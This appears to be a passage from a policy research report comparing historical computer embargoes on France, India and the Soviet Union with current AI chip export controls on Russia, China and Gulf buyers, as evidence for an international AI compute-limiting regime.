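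It was unclear whether this covered computers. Late that year two sales were pending, and Secretary of State Rusk wrote in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that the decision depended largely on whether a refusal would hold back the French enough to justify interfering with trade. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, wanted one of the new giant machines from Control Data or IBM. In May 1965 Washington refused an export licence, according to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013).

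The full ban lasted seventeen months. In October 1966 the two governments agreed that the CEA's civilian side, but not its weapons division, could buy large American computers. A year later the civilian side received a CDC 6600, then about the fastest machine on sale.

France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968 despite the embargo. It had taken eight and a half years from its first atomic test, longer than any of the other four nuclear powers, but the embargo was probably not the main cause. Pierre Billaud ran the CEA's weapons design laboratory from 1962 to 1966. Billaud and Journé (2008), in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, recall that the laboratory already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch, the model that the CDC 6600 displaced as the world's fastest. But it lacked a workable design. The designers were heating the fusion fuel while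 they compressed it, so very little of it burned. In April 1967 a colleague, Michel Carayol, worked out how X-rays from a small atomic explosion could compress the fuel first. The defence ministry had also refused for years to pay for the research.

Billaud had a stake in this question. In June 1965, a month after the American refusal, the head of the fusion branch demanded all the laboratory's computing power for a new simulation program, which he called the only sure way to solve the problem. Billaud thought the problem was conceptual and removed him. But China's experience supports Billaud's view. China went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in under three years, with much less access to Western computers than France had.

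In 1975 Washington was still refusing to let the French weapons division have a large computer. By then Control Data had agreed to sell it a newer model, the CDC 7600, and some American officials wanted concessions from France in return, for example that it sign the 1963 test ban treaty or tighten its rules on nuclear exports. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, two senior aides, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, thought a single computer gave the United States too little leverage to obtain either. They also warned that IBM would protest if its rival got an exception, because officials had consistently told IBM that such sales were forbidden.

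The next year, Kissinger recommended approving the sale in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He thought a refusal might slow French weapons work somewhat but would not prevent it, and that France could try combining several less advanced American computers it already owned instead.

### The Plan Calcul

The embargo helped persuade France to create a computer industry, as did the sale of Bull, its main computer maker, to the American company General Electric in 1964. President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 and formed a new company, CII, out of smaller French firms. The government hoped to start an ordinary industrial business, but the archival history *Plan Calcul* (2022) finds that the state became CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer at once.

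CII was supposed to make medium-sized computers for offices. Mounier-Kuhn describes its plans for a large scientific machine, the P4, as very vague, and CII never built one. The Plan Calcul therefore produced no substitute for the kind of computer whose refusal had helped to inspire it. One of CII's first products was an American design made under licence.

Even French state agencies were reluctant to buy from CII. Mounier-Kuhn, in *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions*, describes how air defence officers kept their IBM machines by arguing that a change would endanger the country. Civilian air traffic controllers had less influence and had to move to CII's incompatible system. American firms kept selling to everyone in France except the nuclear weapons designers, and by 1969 the country had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other except the United States. In 1975 the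 government gave up on an independent CII and merged it with a company controlled by the American firm Honeywell.

France later built some of the world's fastest computers. After it stopped nuclear testing in 1996, it needed simulations to check that its weapons still worked. CEA's *Tera La saga des supercalculateurs* explains that the weapons division bought the first machine in the Tera series from an American manufacturer and could not fix faults itself because the manufacturer kept the design secret, so the division designed the next ones with Bull, which was French again by then. The CEA knew it could not keep such an industry alive alone, so it insisted on machines that Bull could also sell to companies and universities. In November 2010 one of them, Tera-100, was the sixth-fastest computer in the world. But France was not under an embargo at the time, and Tera-100 ran on Intel processors.

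### India and the Cray

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP, an American supercomputer, to improve its weather forecasts. The US government worried that Indian scientists would use it for nuclear weapons or missiles. It stalled, then sold India a version with one processor instead of two and restricted its use. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by the organisation that India set up in response, says instead that the sale was denied.

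India founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988 and gave it three years and 375 million rupees (about $12 million) to build a supercomputer that could do a billion calculations a second. The country's existing mainframes could each do fewer than 10 million, according to Patnaik in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*.

C-DAC could not make a processor as fast as Cray's, so it connected many slower ones. The PARAM 8000, finished in the summer of 1991, had 256 British-made transputers, which are chips designed to work in parallel. Each had a top speed of 4.25 megaflops. C-DAC developed the rest itself, including more than a million lines of software. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) puts the cost at 370 million rupees, compared with up to 300 million for an advanced Cray. For that money, India also got a design it could reproduce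 and 200 trained staff.

The PARAM had a higher top speed than the two-processor Cray X-MP that India had wanted, but it was probably no faster on most programs. Its top speed was just over 1,000 megaflops, about twice the X-MP's. In real use it managed only 100 to 200 megaflops, because the transputers spent much of their time waiting for one another. The X-MP was also an old machine by 1991, when Cray's new C90 came out with a top speed of 16,000 megaflops.

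C-DAC sold 30 PARAMs, four of them abroad, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*. The buyers included research institutes in Russia, which also had trouble buying American supercomputers. India's nuclear and defence laboratories also built computers, because the United States would not let them use a Cray for strategic work. When Cray returned to the Indian market in the 1990s with much better machines, C-DAC's director suspected that the Americans wanted to stop an Indian industry from developing.

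C-DAC next promised a teraflops computer, a thousand times faster than its previous machine, by 1998, but did not finish it until about the end of 2002. An American computer had passed that speed in 1996, and the world's fastest in 2002, in Japan, was about forty times as fast as C-DAC's. Despite the thousandfold improvement over eleven years, India's best machine was no closer to the world's fastest.

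### CoCom and the Soviet copy of IBM

France and India, as friendly or neutral countries, could buy most of what they wanted, but the Soviet Union faced a standing embargo by nearly all the advanced economies. They ran it through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had seventeen members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom kept lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a Communist country had to ask the others, and any one of them could object. But CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish members. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws, some much less strictly than others.

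Soviet engineers could design good computers without help. The BESM-6 of 1967 did about a million operations a second, perhaps a third as many as the CDC 6600. But the Soviet Union struggled to make enough computers and write programs for them, since its many models could not run one another's software.

In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a range of small and large computers that all ran the same programs. According to the history *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), this made it a tempting target, because a country that copied the hardware could also use the software that IBM and its customers had written. In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to rely on foreign designs. Cappiello notes in a thesis on that decision that Western computers were by then so far ahead that many people thought they were well worth the time and cost of acquiring.

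The copying project, called Ryad, became a joint effort with five East European countries in 1969, according to the CIA. The partners hoped to have 35,000 Ryad computers in use by 1980.

The first Ryad machines went into production around 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360. By then IBM had moved on to the System/370, which Soviet engineers copied next. The gap was a little wider for the most powerful machines. The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s roughly matched the Cray-1 of 1976. Copying saved the Soviet Union from some expensive mistakes, but it also guaranteed a lag, because engineers could not start until the original was on sale.

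The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) saw "little prospect for catching up". Most of the reasons it gave had nothing to do with the CoCom embargo. Factories put production quotas ahead of quality, managers gained nothing by taking risks on new technology, and design institutes sometimes produced computers that a factory had to redesign before it could build them. The embargo probably made one of the other problems worse. Soviet engineers were behind in using computers to design chips and machines, partly because they were short of good computers.

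Smuggling and competition between members also weakened CoCom's controls. In 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of a powerful American VAX computer that a smuggler was sending to the Soviet Union through South Africa. When President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency Tass in 1978, Tass bought French machines from the company that had absorbed CII. The earlier embargo on France had thus helped to create a supplier for the Soviet Union, the main target of the controls.

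Strict enforcement also had political drawbacks. Romania hoped that a joint venture with Control Data would help it buy a large computer for oil exploration and become less dependent on Moscow. No US government department would support the sale, according to Phenomenal World (2021).

CoCom closed in 1994. The evidence does not allow a precise estimate of how much of the Soviet lag it caused, because no country had both the same planning system and free access to Western computers. Still, the lag lasted more than twenty years, even though the Soviet Union had many excellent mathematicians and put great effort into computing.

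### Russia since 2022

American export controls on Russia's weapons laboratories continued after the Cold War. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* describes licence applications from the 1990s, including one for an IBM machine for Arzamas-16, where the first Soviet atomic bomb was made. Arzamas-16 got IBM computers anyway, from an IBM subsidiary that pleaded guilty in 1998 to selling them without a licence and paid $8.5 million.

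The controls became much broader after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. More than thirty governments stopped or restricted sales to Russia of chips, computers and the machines that make them. They had to organise this outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, because it includes Russia and decides by consensus.

Russia could not replace the chips with domestic ones. Its processor designers had relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which cut them off. Russia's most advanced chip factory works at about 90 nanometres, a level that leading companies reached around 2003, and cannot make modern AI chips.

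Russia imports embargoed electronics through third countries, mainly China and Hong Kong, with smaller flows through Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of the goods it most needed for weapons, many of them electronic, were only about 10% lower in value in the first ten months of 2023 than before the controls. They and their colleagues also catalogued about 2,800 foreign parts recovered from Russian weapons. Companies based in the sanctioning countries made 95% of these parts, and American companies alone made 72%.

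Those figures make the controls look weaker than they were, because Russia was paying much more for each part. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by an average of 87% for Russia and 9% for other countries. If Russia paid a similar premium on all these imports in 2023, a 10% fall in value would mean it received only about half as many goods as before.

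Frontier AI needs thousands of expensive chips. These should be easier to track than the handful of ordinary chips a missile needs, which distributors sell by the million, but some have reached Russia too. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped Russia about 1,100 Dell servers for roughly $300 million. The servers were of a type that holds eight AI chips from Nvidia or AMD, and the price of about $270,000 a server was close to normal.

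Russian AI has suffered nonetheless, and in 2026 no Russian model was close to the frontier. In November 2025 the country's fastest entry in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, was still a machine that the internet company Yandex had built with Nvidia chips in 2021, though Russian owners may have stopped reporting new ones. Yandex started one of its main language models from the published weights of Qwen, a Chinese model, and the bank T-Bank did the same. The state-controlled bank Sber trained its own model and in November 2025 released a version with 702 billion weights, of which 36 billion are active at a time.

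But Sber's model would probably break the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token (a fragment of a word). A model of this size passes 10^24 FLOP after 4.6 trillion tokens, and developers commonly use more than ten trillion. If the Indian shipment held about 8,000 chips as fast as an H100, it alone could do 10^24 operations in under four days with the chips running at 40% of their top speed.

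### How an embargo creates an industry

Export controls can push the target towards self-sufficiency, as their opponents often argue. Before an embargo, a local computer maker has to persuade customers to give up a better foreign product. Once the embargo begins, hospitals, weather offices and weapons laboratories have to buy local computers or do without. The government pays for development because it now sees computers as a matter of security, and the lack of imports protects the first, inferior models from competition until their makers can improve them.

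Engineers matter as much as money. An embargo can bring home those who trained abroad by giving them something important to build, though these four cases offer little evidence of that. Two American engineers who had spied for the Soviet Union fled there and helped to found its microelectronics centre at Zelenograd. In Russia, by contrast, the digital minister said that about 100,000 computer specialists, a tenth of the total, left the country in 2022.

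The protection from foreign competition that helps a domestic industry start can also keep it mediocre. Customers with no alternative will buy bad computers, as Soviet ministries did, and influential customers will find a way to avoid them, as French air defence did. The protection also ends when the sanctioning state relaxes its controls. When Cray returned to India, C-DAC had to compete with machines far better than the ones the embargo had kept out.

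| Target | What it built | How it compared | What it still needed from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1966–75 | Medium-sized office computers | No replacement for the large machines refused | Large computers, some designs |
| India, 1988–2002 | PARAM parallel computers | Near the denied Cray in 1991, about six years late to a teraflops | Processors |
| Soviet Union, 1967–91 | Copies of IBM mainframes, some original supercomputers | Seven to nine years behind | Designs and software |
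| Russia since 2022 | Language models | Well behind the frontier | AI chips, often model weights |
| France since 1996, without an embargo | Tera supercomputers | Among the ten fastest in 2010 | Processors |

France reached the frontier only in the last of these cases, when it could buy the world's best processors and had to design computers that other customers would choose. India's quick success in 1991 also depended on imported chips. The United States had restricted exports of complete supercomputers, but C-DAC could buy the small processors to build one and then had to do the hard work of connecting and programming them. India was therefore only partly self-sufficient in building the PARAM.

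The Soviet Union had to reproduce almost everything, from chips to disk drives, and fell behind in most of it. A state under an AI chip embargo would be in a position closer to the Soviet Union's, because connecting processors and writing software would achieve little if nobody would sell it the processors. China, which has a much larger economy and chip industry than any of these targets had, is now attempting the harder task of making the chips itself.

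### Lagging behind a frontier that has stopped

An embargo lowers p, the target's chance of success in the earlier formula, but this effect can fade as the target's own industry grows. CoCom's members could accept this because their own computers were improving too, so by the time the Soviet Union matched a System/360, the West was using something better.

An AI regime would work differently because its members would promise to stop advancing, so an outside state could catch up without having to progress faster than they do. If members limited training runs to 10^24 FLOP, a state seven years behind today's frontier could reach that frontier in seven years and then overtake them. It could exceed the limit long before then, as Sber's model probably has.

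A delay of seven to nine years, like the one CoCom achieved, could still be very valuable to the coalition. It would provide some of the time that Scher and colleagues want for learning how to make superintelligence safe. But the delay would probably be shorter for a state that had stockpiled advanced chips before the regime began, or that could train a more capable model on the same chips each year as algorithms improved. The French bomb designers needed an idea rather than more computing power, because they already had enough when Washington refused them more.

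## China since 2019: AI chips and models under export controls

Until 2019 Chinese companies could buy almost any chip on the world market, and few chose Chinese ones. Since then the United States has cut them off, step by step, from the best AI chips and from much of what they need to make their own. No earlier computer embargo targeted a country with so large a share of the world's electronics industry.

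The export controls test denial more than deterrence, because Washington never offered to sell China the chips if it limited its AI, so Beijing had no demand to meet. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the aim as restricting China's supply of compute while America and its partners add to their own, in order "to push China back as far as possible". China's decision to keep developing AI is therefore weak evidence about deterrence. The number of chips it has and the quality of its models are much better evidence of how far a coalition can hold back a great power by withholding hardware.

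### Seven years of rules and reversals

| Date | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Washington required a licence for sales of American technology to Huawei, the telecoms and chip design company | Huawei stockpiled chips, and in 2020 a wider rule stopped Taiwan's TSMC from making its designs |
| 2019 | The Dutch government held back a chipmaking machine that China's SMIC had ordered | SMIC got more out of older machines |
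| October 2022 | Washington banned sales of the fastest AI chips and many chipmaking tools | Nvidia designed the H800 to fit the limits |
| October 2023 | Washington tightened the limits | Nvidia designed the slower H20 |
| December 2024 | Washington restricted the special memory that AI chips use | Chinese firms had already stockpiled it |
| April 2025 | Washington required a licence for the H20 | Smuggling grew |
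| July 2025 | Washington allowed H20 sales again | Beijing restricted H20 imports |
| January 2026 | Washington began considering licences for the faster H200 | Beijing let in only a few |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips | Future sales are in doubt |

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, never received its machine for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features on a chip. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells such machines. SMIC can print fine features with older equipment by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips. In August 2023 Huawei surprised analysts with a phone that used a 7-nanometre SMIC chip made this way. Wilse-Samson notes in *Chapter 4* of an online textbook that a low proportion of these chips were reportedly usable.

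The rules on finished chips set technical limits, and Nvidia twice designed a chip for China that stayed just inside them. The H800 had the processor of an H100 but slower links to other chips. The H20 had a much weaker processor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban, which provided only about 220,000 H100-equivalents of compute.

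The memory controls had a different weakness in that everyone expected them. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory in the last months of 2024. Huawei also obtained about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC that year through another company, according to Epoch AI's study of whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia by 2030. These purchases supplied most of Huawei's AI chips in 2025. A coalition that negotiates a chip embargo in public for a year would also give an outside state time to stockpile.

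In April 2025 the US government banned sales of the H20 to China, which it had previously allowed. The ban cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to ITIF (2025), a think tank that opposed it. The government allowed sales again three months later, after China had restricted exports of rare earth metals. By then the Chinese government no longer wanted Chinese companies to buy the chip.

The same thing happened with the H200, on a larger scale. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October. But Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, even though Chinese AI companies were short of chips, and about 600,000 H200s piled up in Hong Kong. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so those chips have about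 two-thirds as much computing power as the chips Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend, and depends on SMIC to make the processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of these chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In total compute, Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much.

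The analysts reached the Huawei figure by counting memory rather than processors. They worked out how many chips Huawei could make with each supply of memory it could use. AI chips spend much of their time fetching data, so they need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers beside the processor. Few companies can make HBM, and China's main producer, CXMT, has only just started.

About half of the 1.5 million chips will use ordinary memory instead of HBM, which limits their uses. Another 430,000 will use the rest of the 2024 stockpile together with HBM smuggled in during 2025. Newly smuggled HBM will supply 80,000 more, and Chinese HBM only 240,000. The analysts compared each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. They are least sure about smuggling, which they inferred from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors. Huawei's share reaches only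 6% even at the extremes of their estimates.

Top speeds also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

The stockpile should run out by the end of 2026. If Huawei then has to rely on Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects its output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Better chips will not close the gap soon either. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and without EUV machines SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking processors on top of each other, but it does not expect to do this with its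 AI chips until 2030.

Seven years of export controls have left China far behind Nvidia, but it still has far more chips than it would need to break a regime's fixed compute limit. With chips running at 40% of their top speed, 1% of Huawei's 2026 output could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over three days.

The controls also haven't ruined Huawei. Its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, when it lost access to TSMC, but recovered to 862 billion (about $120 billion) by 2024, mostly from phones and network equipment. Nvidia has done worse in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, though it sold some chips there again in 2026. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein forecast that Chinese producers will be able to meet all of China's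 demand for AI chips by 2028.

That forecast and Epoch AI's could both be right, because they compare Chinese supply with different things. Bernstein compared it with what Chinese customers are likely to buy, and Epoch AI compared it with Nvidia's worldwide sales. China could meet its own demand and still have a small fraction of America's compute, because its AI companies have less money to spend. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

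This difference in income makes the effect of the controls harder to measure. Using customs records and estimates of Chinese production, Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. American companies would probably have bought more than Chinese ones even without the controls. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, and some of that gap is also due to money.

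### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI arrived at this in two ways. First, its analysts added up the chips that public allegations said had left the legal market, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest case involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of sending $2.5 billion of hardware to a front company that passed most of it on to China. Another involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000. The analysts then lowered the total to allow for false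 allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They guessed that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

The second method multiplied the likely number of vendors in China by the likely sales of each. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so vendors advertise, and reporters had found dozens. This method gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although the two calculations share some cases and both rely on very uncertain numbers.

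Customs data provide a separate check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' records of the same trade rarely match, and these records include ordinary servers as well as AI servers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses prices to distinguish the two. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and hardly anything except an AI server costs that much.

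Nanos and colleagues, who sell data on the chip industry, think restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and the cooling is included, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. Their estimate is well above Epoch AI's median, but it includes most of 2026, when smuggling seems to have increased.

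Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the US Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted it, then delayed restricting the company for months. The department restricted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, after leaks had turned the case into a scandal. Ten days later, senators questioned Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

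### How far behind the models are

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the United States and its allies as dominant in chips but level with China in AI models. Most measurements show Chinese models a few months behind American ones.

Analysts usually measure how far Chinese models trail American ones by taking a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and finding when an American model first reached it. Most of these comparisons cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because nearly all the best ones are Chinese.

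| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| The same model and index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Average on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The first two figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The gap then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. A single figure therefore depends on the date of measurement, and Epoch AI's four-month average is a better guide to the year.

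The last two rows are from *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 tests. Developers can train on public test questions or similar ones, which raises a model's score more than its ability. If secret questions are the fairer test, the true gap is about twice the gap measured on public ones. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, finds the opposite trend, with the gap shrinking from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026, but it relies on a single index.

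The gap between Chinese and American models can look even smaller at a single moment. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By early December it trailed the leaders by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Stronger American models had come out in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis also changes its tests between versions of the index, so the two gaps may not be comparable.

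None of these figures compares the two countries' best models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 and described it as a rival to the leading American models, but did not publish its weights, so comparisons of open-weight models leave it out. American companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release a model that does, which would make the real gap longer than the public record shows.

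### Why the models are closer than the chips

The United States has added about seven times as much compute as China since 2022. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. At that rate, Chinese companies with a seventh of the compute for each training run would need roughly 21 months to match an American model if their compute did not grow, and roughly 13 months if it doubled every year. The measured gap is between two and ten months, so something else must be helping them.

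Chinese developers have coped with the controls partly through efficiency. In late 2024, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which is faster than the usual 16-bit. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, skeptics of the controls took this as proof that a frontier company does not need huge amounts of hardware. But V3 also depended on a loophole, because Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit the first set of limits. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them too.

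Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, costs far less than discovering how to produce such answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nobody outside those companies knows how much their models improved as a result.

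Until Washington restricted the practice in November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips in data centres abroad, including types they were not allowed to import. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that no rule capped how much they rented and that cloud companies do not publish the amount. Epoch AI's 10% figure counts chips by location, so Chinese companies have had access to more computing power than it shows. The seven-to-one ratio therefore overstates America's advantage.

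Chinese companies could train large models only because they had access to chips that were smuggled, rented or obtained through loopholes in the export controls. Before 2026 they almost never trained them on Chinese hardware. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* found that only two of the models it counted as developed solely in China up to 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

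Distillation would be less useful to a state outside an AI regime if the regime's members stopped building better models. The state could distil the models they had already released, but it would then have to find further improvements by running experiments on its own chips. The four-month gap is therefore a poor guide to how quickly China could advance alone. Withholding chips would probably slow China more in that situation than it does today.

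### The case that the controls work

Supporters of the controls point to the wide and growing gap between American and Chinese chips. Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as fast as Huawei's on paper, and Epoch AI expects it to be more than 17 times as fast in 2027. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, attributes much of the gap to American and allied controls. The two things holding Huawei back are that it cannot buy EUV machines and cannot legally buy foreign HBM, and its engineers can do little about either.

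On this view, Chinese models are close to American ones because China obtained compute despite the controls. Smugglers supplied perhaps a third of its compute, and cloud companies rented out more. Nvidia's special chips and the memory stockpile also helped. All of these relied on gaps in the rules or their enforcement, which governments can close. Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington closed the gaps and withdrew the H200 licences, American compute in 2027 would be twelve times what Chinese companies can use, instead of six.

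Chinese companies' choices suggest that they have no good substitute for Nvidia's chips. They have paid smugglers large premiums for Nvidia chips, even though they could buy Huawei's legally. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia after its attempt to use Huawei's Ascend chips failed.

### The case that the controls built a rival

Opponents of the controls instead compare what China could make before them with what it can make now. In 2019 Huawei had designed an AI chip, but TSMC manufactured it, and most Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia. China made neither 7-nanometre chips nor high-bandwidth memory then, and it now makes both. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argues that the controls sped this up and took away sales that Nvidia needs to pay for its next generation of chips.

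As in earlier embargoes, Huawei has gained customers who would otherwise have bought American chips, and these customers find faults in its software that Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI thinks the controls are holding Huawei back on the whole, but agrees that this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at a single site. If DeepSeek can train a leading model there, other Chinese companies will find it much easier to do the same.

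The most serious version of this argument is that the United States gave up leverage by cutting off chips in advance. While China depended on American chips, the United States could have threatened to cut them off in a crisis, or if China broke an AI agreement. The early cutoff also gave China a reason never to depend on American chips again. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong suggest that the Chinese government has decided to avoid that dependence.

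IFP, an American think tank that supports the controls, replies that China would have pursued its own chips anyway and would have reserved part of its market for them. The history partly supports this. The Chinese government set up a large national fund for the chip industry in 2014, five years before Washington restricted Huawei. But even with that fund, Huawei stayed with TSMC and Chinese AI companies stayed with Nvidia until the controls led them to leave.

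### What would settle the argument

The two sides disagree mainly about how much China's chip production depends on American policy. Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 show why this matters. They give the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute that Chinese companies own or rent.

| American policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
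| Sell and rent compute to China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If China's output will grow at the same rate whatever Washington does, strict controls leave America further ahead, whether that rate is slow or fast. But if strict controls would make Chinese output grow fast and selling chips to China would keep it slow, America would have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy, and the controls would have gained nothing.

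When Washington relaxed its export controls in 2025 and 2026, Beijing kept most of the chips out and continued building its own industry. This is some evidence that looser controls no longer slow Chinese chip production. They might have slowed it in 2019, before Beijing had seen how easily it could be cut off. An AI coalition that has embargoed a large state should likewise expect that a later offer of chips may not make that state dependent again.

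Huawei's production in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of the controls, because its stockpile of foreign memory will be gone. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support only about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. If Huawei makes several times that many without smuggled parts, the controls will have delayed China less than their supporters think. If its output falls when the stockpile runs out, then much of China's apparent capacity to make AI chips depended on stockpiled Korean memory and Taiwanese wafers.

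On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but nearly as much as Nvidia's entire output for 2026. The controls could therefore work as intended until the end of the decade and still leave China with a chip industry that no embargo could shut down.

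The useful evidence on models will come from the new limits on renting chips and the crackdown on smuggling. If these measures hold and Chinese models' lag on secret tests grows from under a year to about two years, then compute was the constraint, and rented and smuggled chips had masked it. If Chinese companies stay a few months behind while training on Huawei's chips, then denying hardware to a country with this many skilled engineers delays its models much less than its chips.

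## The Gulf states and Southeast Asia: conditions on chip sales to dependent buyers

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia make no chips that could train a leading model, whereas China makes some of its own AI chips, though far fewer than it wants. Nearly all the chips the three countries buy are American designs whose sale Washington can block. They depend on the United States for chips much as South Korea and Taiwan once depended on it for reactors and protection. Washington has used this dependence to win real concessions, although smaller ones than an AI regime would need.

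### G42 gives up Chinese equipment

The UAE's main AI company is G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 used equipment from Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, which made American officials worry that any chips it bought would end up helping China. In October 2023 the United States began requiring a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to the UAE. In January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42.

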